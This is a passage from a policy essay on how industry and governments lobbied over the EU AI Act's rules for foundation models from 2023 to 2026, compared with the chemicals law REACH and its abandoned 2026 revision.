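The method misses undeclared meetings and may miss meetings about the Act that were listed under a general title. It also counts meetings about AI that had nothing to do with the Act. The figures are good evidence that companies had far more access than campaigners did, but they don't show what anyone said or whether it changed the text. They also group all companies as one interest, although a bank or hospital supplier that uses AI has good reason to want duties placed on the developer. Of the 277 meetings held by MEPs, 225 took place before the June vote, in which Parliament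 adopted heavier duties for foundation models than the other institutions did in their formal positions.

### The start-ups and the three governments

Trilogues began in June 2023. The American companies now argued less about whether to regulate foundation models than about which ones to regulate and how. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several of their papers from the Swedish government. In September Google wanted rules only for "the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Microsoft accepted technical documentation, according to Wang, but wanted to remove Parliament's references to independent experts. The US government had suggested in August that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the summary of copyrighted training data, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome". Meta sent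 governments a 134-page table that set its own wording beside the three institutions'.

By October negotiators were considering a stricter tier for "very capable" models, with outside audits. In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan, Microsoft asked them to regulate only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as clear evidence of inside knowledge. Microsoft may well have had some, but Google had already asked in September for a focus on the most capable models, so the idea was not secret. Google then opposed the new tier, comparing it to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

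European companies had meanwhile started a campaign of their own. At the end of June, about 150 of them signed an open letter warning of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" and of a productivity gap with the United States. The letter's initiators included Cédric O, a former French digital minister and co-founding adviser of Mistral AI, a French start-up that was a few months old and had raised €105 million within weeks of its founding. According to Wang, O had supported stricter AI regulation as a minister.

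Mistral met the Commission's digital department in July and had three meetings with MEPs in October. Wang, citing campaign groups that investigated the German start-up Aleph Alpha, reports that it had 12 meetings with members of the federal government between June and November, including one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Both start-ups argued for regulating the uses of AI models rather than the models themselves. Mistral's investors included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, so the start-ups' interests were not purely European.

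On 9 November France, Germany and Italy told other governments that they opposed binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) made the paper public on 19 November. The mandatory part was a "model card" for each model, giving information such as its size, intended use, limitations and the results of bias and security tests. Developers who broke the code would face no sanctions at first. After a period of observation, the EU could create penalties if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency rules.

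The three governments said they wanted European developers to be able to compete, objected to "un-tested norms" and argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology. They also rejected separate tiers for larger and smaller models. According to The Decoder, they feared that customers would trust smaller European developers less if binding rules covered only the large, mostly American ones.

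The governments' argument about applications and technology is almost word for word what Microsoft had told the Commission in March. It was also the principle behind the Commission's original proposal, so the governments did not need Microsoft to suggest it. The governments differed from Microsoft on tiers, since Microsoft wanted rules only for the most capable models.

### The December deal

Under the Council's voting rules, the three governments needed only one ally to block a deal. Spain, which held the Council presidency, sought a compromise, and in a note of 28 November it described its proposal as containing "only very limited obligations". Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate it, document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they might cause serious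 harm across the EU, would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks.

The presidency proposed to identify these models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Using more than 10²⁶ operations would count as a sign of systemic risk, as would having 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

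Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December that made this draft stricter in one respect and looser in another. They lowered the computing threshold to 10²⁵, a tenth of the earlier figure, which brought in more models. According to Wang, GPT-4 was the only model above it at the time. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission can update the criteria as the technology develops. But negotiators also limited the duty to evaluate models to those with systemic risk. These evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the evaluation duty alongside those on risk, incidents and cybersecurity.

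Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, all other developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a systemic risk. Developers can rely on a code of practice, which was to be written later, to show that they comply. Genna recalls that the agreement remained uncertain until national representatives approved it on 2 February 2024. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May.

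| Text | Documentation | Copyright | Risk assessment and testing | Computing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No specific duty | None | No specific duty | None |
| Council, December 2022 | Left to a later act | None | Left to a later act | None |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Summary of copyrighted training data, for generative models | All foundation models | None |
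| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Model card | None | Test results in the model card | None; tiers rejected |
| Council presidency, 28 November 2023 | All general-purpose models | Policy and training summary, for all models | Evaluation for all; risk assessment for models with systemic risk | 10²⁶ |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | All, with an open-source exemption | Policy and training summary, for all models | Only models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ |

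### Did lobbying water down the Act?

The Act is much stricter than the Commission's proposal, because it places binding duties on foundation model developers, who originally had none. It is weaker on the whole than Parliament's text. Most developers no longer have to assess risks or test their models, and the duty to test no longer includes the independent experts whom Microsoft wanted to remove. The Act goes further than Parliament on copyright, however. Parliament wanted only developers of generative models to summarise their training data, and only the copyrighted material in it, whereas the Act requires every developer to summarise its training content in general. Google, Microsoft and Meta had all asked for the summary requirement to be removed.

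Neither the 2021 proposal nor Parliament's text shows what the EU would have adopted without lobbying. The proposal predates ChatGPT, so some of the later tightening reflects changes in technology and public attention. Parliament's text was an opening position, and its negotiators could expect to give some of it up. Measured against the high-risk label that Benifei and Tudorache proposed in early 2023, even Parliament's text was a retreat. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing requirements for foundation models, but it published this before the December deal, which introduced several.

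In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, Wachter (2024), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that lobbying by large technology companies and member states watered down much of the Act, leaving it with weak oversight, broad exceptions and a reliance on self-regulation and self-certification. Wachter judges the law mainly by how well it protects people from harm. That is a reasonable test of a law, but a loophole can have causes other than lobbying. One that Wachter mentions is the Spanish presidency's fear, as its term was about to end, that its Belgian successor would shelve the whole project.

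In a thesis that uses process tracing to explain the shift between June and December 2023, Wang attributes it mainly to the European start-ups. The American companies had lobbied intensively before June, but Parliament still added duties. Mistral and Aleph Alpha became active after June, and the text was then weakened. They used much the same argument as the Americans, that strict rules would damage Europe's competitiveness, so Wang concludes that the content of their lobbying was not decisive. Wang gives more weight to their privileged access to their own governments, which also trusted them more.

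The timing fits this account, but after June, as the start-ups arrived, the decision also moved from Parliament alone to negotiations in which national governments had an equal say. The Council's position on foundation models was already looser, so a compromise would probably have been weaker than Parliament's text even if Mistral had never existed. Wang also found few records of American companies lobbying national governments directly, but the papers from Sweden show that Google, Microsoft and Meta did so in writing.

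France and Germany had their own reason to listen to the start-ups, because both wanted a domestic AI industry. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI there. The meetings may have changed ministers' minds or given them arguments for a policy they already favoured. The start-ups and their governments lost on important points. The final Act has the two tiers that the governments rejected. It also requires companies to disclose a summary of their training data, although Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had opposed disclosing training data.

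## How far the REACH precedent fits, and what 2025 and 2026 add

People compared REACH with AI regulation before the AI Act existed, but not to predict lobbying. In *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, Dodds (2020) treated REACH as a possible model for regulating AI. Companies that register the same substance under REACH share test results to limit animal testing. Dodds suggested that makers of systems such as facial recognition could likewise register their systems, test them by agreed methods and share data. The post was a thought experiment and did not discuss lobbying.

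Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the AI Act would change products and laws outside the EU. They mention REACH as an EU rule with influence abroad, but their detailed case studies are of data protection, product liability and product safety. They came close to forecasting lobbying when they wrote that foreign governments and AI companies might want a larger part in EU lawmaking. They based this on the Act's likely effects abroad, not on the chemical companies' lobbying over REACH.

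Campaign groups have compared lobbying spending by the chemical and technology industries. In May 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Toxics and their lobby firepower* found that seven of the 50 biggest spenders in the EU's lobby register were chemical lobbies. Together they declared €33.5 million a year, more than the technology or energy lobbies in the same group. *Innovation or irrelevance*, from SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, puts technology ahead, with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spending over €35 million in 2025. The two totals cover different years and kinds of organisation. Lobbyists declare the figures themselves, and the chemical total may count some money twice, because companies such as BASF pay fees to associations that are also on the list. The Observatory's data start in 2012, so they do not cover the original fight over REACH.

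None of these works used REACH to predict the lobbying over foundation models. The similarities between the two fights are visible in hindsight, when matching parts are easy to pick out.

### Similar arguments, different results

Chemical companies offered their voluntary programme of 1998 as an alternative to the Commission's plan, but REACH made safety data compulsory. In 2023 Microsoft pressed for voluntary commitments on AI. The AI Act kept a voluntary element, the code of practice, but attached it to binding duties, so a developer that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law. The Act contains the binding rules that France, Germany and Italy had opposed, so SOMO is wrong to write that the self-regulation they had proposed was "the version that prevailed" in December 2023.

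Both industries also warned that Europe would fall behind its competitors. According to SOMO, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. The think tank's parent organisation receives money from Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, among others, but told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without their funding. The estimated cost comes to less than 0.1% of EU GDP a year, much less than the 2.9% loss that Arthur D. Little had forecast from REACH.

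Small firms played a larger part in the AI fight. In the REACH fight, CEFIC, led by multinationals, had spoken for small chemical companies. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were young companies lobbying for themselves, so critics could less easily dismiss their complaints as a cover for larger firms, although Mistral had American investors.

The call for "risk-based" rules had much the same logic in both fights. In chemicals policy, hazard is the harm a substance can cause, while risk also depends on how much of it reaches people or the environment. CEFIC wanted decisions based on risk, which would let a dangerous substance stay on sale if its users kept exposure low. Technology companies argued that a model is not risky in itself and that rules should apply to risky uses. Either approach moves some of the burden from the maker to the user. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*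 calls "risk-based" a talking point for avoiding rules on how companies develop foundation models. The phrase did serve that purpose, although the risk-based principle came from the Commission itself.

EU lawmakers partly accepted the argument both times but made exceptions for the most dangerous products. These exceptions include REACH's limits on adequate control and the AI Act's requirement to test models with systemic risk, whatever their intended use. Both laws also rely on rough measures of size, tonnes sold in REACH and computing operations in the AI Act, which officials can check more easily than risk.

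Large member states intervened at an earlier stage on REACH than on the AI Act. The leaders' letter of 2003 came more than three years before REACH became law, while France, Germany and Italy circulated their paper on foundation models only a month before the final deal. France had two years to move towards stricter rules on REACH, but no government had that long in 2023. The 2023 paper has the clearer link to industry. According to Social Europe, officials from the three countries had met technology companies that October to discuss industrial cooperation on AI, whereas no published document shows how the 2003 letter came about.

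US officials objected to both laws, but the evidence that they cooperated with companies is much stronger for REACH because of Barbara Norton's memo and Colin Powell's cables. The American comments on the AI Act in 2022 and 2023 resemble the companies' positions, but officials and companies may simply have seen the same problem.

### Where the comparison is weaker

BASF and Bayer had factories and workers in Europe, so a German chancellor who defended them was defending existing jobs. The leading AI developers are mostly American. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, published in the European economy newsletter Silicon Continent, counts 40 large foundation models from US companies in 2024, 15 from China and three from the EU. When France and Germany supported Mistral and Aleph Alpha, they were protecting an industry they hoped to develop. American developers had less to offer European governments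 directly, which helps explain why the European start-ups mattered.

AI also changed faster than chemicals had. REACH dealt mainly with substances that had been on sale for decades, and much of the dispute was over who should pay to fill gaps in the data. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and lawmakers then had to write rules for products that few of them had considered. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* argues that developers have a large advantage in such debates because only a handful of companies can afford to build these models. Chemical companies had a similar advantage because they knew their own recipes and markets, but officials had been regulating their products for years.

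The starting point matters more for measuring influence. The Commission began with a broad plan for chemicals and then removed duties from it, so comparing the drafts of May and October 2003 shows which requests it granted. On foundation models, companies were partly trying to prevent rules that nobody had yet written, and successful lobbying of that kind leaves little trace in the drafts.

SOMO argues that technology companies had shaped the AI Act before there was any draft. In 2018 the Commission set up an expert group to write ethical guidelines for AI, and by SOMO's count 37 of its 56 members represented the technology industry. The Commission later modelled the Act on product-safety law, which leaves many details to private standards bodies where industry has strong influence. The EU had regulated machines and toys this way for decades, so the group's membership does not prove that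 the group caused this choice. The reliance on standards had consequences in 2025, when the standards were late.

### The code of practice and American pressure

The code of practice gave companies another chance to influence the rules after the Act had passed. In April 2025, while independent experts were still drafting it, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object. The Commission published the finished code in July. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused, arguing that it went further than the Act.

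Anthropic also signed the code. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that in spring 2026 the company briefed the Commission on Mythos, a model it had decided not to release because it could exploit software flaws. Anthropic was already in regular contact with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, because the code commits signatories to dealing with cybersecurity risks. The code is backed by the AI Act, but no comparable law backed the chemical industry's voluntary programme.

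American pressure has become more forceful since the REACH years. The Bush administration relied on embassies, talking points and objections at the World Trade Organization. According to SOMO, the second Trump administration has called the AI Act and two other EU digital laws "anti-American" and threatened trade retaliation. SOMO writes that the pressure on all three laws "is working", but also that the EU has so far continued to defend the two that cover competition and online platforms.

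Companies also kept up their own lobbying. SOMO reports that in the first half of 2025 large technology companies averaged more than one meeting per working day with senior Commission staff, most often about AI. Campaigners had a harder time. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum, the only formal channel for civil society to take part in implementing the law, and applications to join closed in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute reported that seven months later the forum still did not exist, and that 35 organisations and researchers had complained to the AI Office.

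### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the proposal to delayed standards, unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected. The delayed standards were the most concrete problem, because companies had to meet the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 and many of the standards meant to show them how were not ready. Manufacturers also complained of having to satisfy both the AI Act and older safety laws for the same machine. The Commission argued in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the changes would make the Act easier for businesses to apply while keeping its benefits for safety and society.

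Supporters of simplification could also cite Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. His 2024 report on competitiveness, written for the Commission, named the Act as an example of over-regulation. SOMO objected that Draghi heard from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft but only one consumer organisation. Silicon Continent argued that the EU was simplifying too little, because its bills extended deadlines and cut reporting requirements without changing the substance of the laws.

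In spring 2026, talks on the amendment collapsed over machinery and medical devices. The centre-right in Parliament, with German support, wanted these products to follow their own safety laws instead of the AI Act. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, made a late push for this, but the Social Democrats in his coalition urged their members in the European Parliament to vote against it, warning that it would create gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones.

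Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. According to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026), they took machinery out of the Act, as the German company Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had asked. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as biometrics and law enforcement to December 2027 and added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The European Consumer Organisation regretted the weaker Act, while the technology lobby CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted lawmakers to go further. The amendment took effect on 27 July.

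The omnibus mainly changed the rules for high-risk systems and left the central duties on general-purpose models in place. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes as later deadlines for high-risk AI, new bans, more freedom to use personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. It mentions no cut in model developers' duties. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. That strengthens the regulator, but companies may also prefer dealing with one authority rather than 27. CEFIC had asked for a central agency in 2003 for similar reasons.

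The politics of the omnibus resemble those of REACH more closely than the 2023 dispute did. Established European manufacturers wanted relief for their own products, the German government took up their case, and they got part of what they wanted. SOMO attributes the omnibus to lobbying by large technology companies. Those companies certainly had the access, and they gain from the delay wherever they sell high-risk systems, but the duties aimed most directly at them survived. EU leaders had also asked for simpler rules in general. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists ten omnibus packages put forward since February 2025, on subjects from agriculture to defence, and lobbying over AI cannot explain all of them.

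### The abandoned revision of REACH

REACH came up for revision in the same years. In October 2020 the Commission promised to close gaps in the law. Its ideas included registering polymers and restricting the most harmful chemicals to essential uses. It also considered a "mixture" factor, an extra safety margin for people's exposure to many chemicals at once, because REACH mostly assesses substances one at a time.

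Corporate Europe Observatory thought that the environment department had largely won the internal argument in 2020, but that the mood turned after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised prices. In June 2024 CEFIC asked a senior Commission official to keep the revision out of the plan for the next Commission's first 100 days, according to the official record in ToxicDocs' *meeting with CEFIC* (2024). In February 2025 CEFIC published a ten-point plan for simplifying REACH, which again stressed risk over hazard. That April the Commission presented its own ideas to national officials. Agence Europe's *European Commission's proposals for revising REACH regulation* (2025) reported that the European Environmental Bureau had found seven of CEFIC's ten points among them. The count comes from an opponent of CEFIC and does not show that the Commission took the ideas from CEFIC.

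Corporate Europe Observatory published another count of meetings in February 2026. Using minutes from 2025, it found that the Commission's president and other commissioners concerned with REACH had met industry 93 times. Food Packaging Forum's *Analysis shows ongoing lobbying efforts from chemicals industry against REACH revision* gives the number of meetings with campaign groups as 14 in its introduction but 19 in the main text. Industry therefore had 83–87% of the meetings with the two groups, close to its 86.6% share of the Commission's AI meetings in 2023. In five of the 93 meetings, companies appeared to favour a more ambitious revision, so industry was not united.

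The industry had a reasonable case for putting enforcement before new duties. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, describes high energy and raw-material costs and competition from foreign companies that ignore EU rules. Inspectors carried out 2,603 checks in 29 countries and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. A European company that has paid to register a substance is at a disadvantage against an importer that has not, and stricter rules without better enforcement would increase that disadvantage.

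Campaigners replied that weak rules are expensive too. EEB's *Statement on REACH revision* (2026) cites a study of PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals", published by the Commission. The study estimated that continued PFAS pollution would cost about €440 billion by 2050, and that the EU could save €110 billion of that by stopping releases at the source by 2040.

In September 2025 the Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first version of the revision. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision, because companies needed legal certainty. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) interprets this as a response to pressure from member states, especially Germany, and political parties. CEFIC and the German association VCI supported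 the decision, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*. But six months earlier EU leaders had called for a revision to make the industry more competitive, so when the Commission dropped it, companies also lost a chance to loosen the main text.

Companies asked the EU to leave REACH alone but to reopen the AI Act, and both requests made sense for them. Chemical companies had spent years adapting to REACH, and revising it could add duties. Companies facing the AI Act's high-risk rules did not yet have to comply, so a delay could save them money.

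The Commission now plans to change REACH only through comitology, in which it amends technical annexes with national officials instead of sending a new law through Parliament and the Council. It appears to have dropped the registration of polymers, according to *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026). The polymer exemption it announced in October 2003 has therefore outlasted the attempt to remove it. The Commission could still tighten other rules. It could require more data on low-volume substances, and in August 2026 its environment department drew attention to research supporting the mixture assessment factor.

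In November 2026, ministers approved an omnibus on chemical labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers. It postpones the revised labelling rules from 2028 to 2030, as The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reported.
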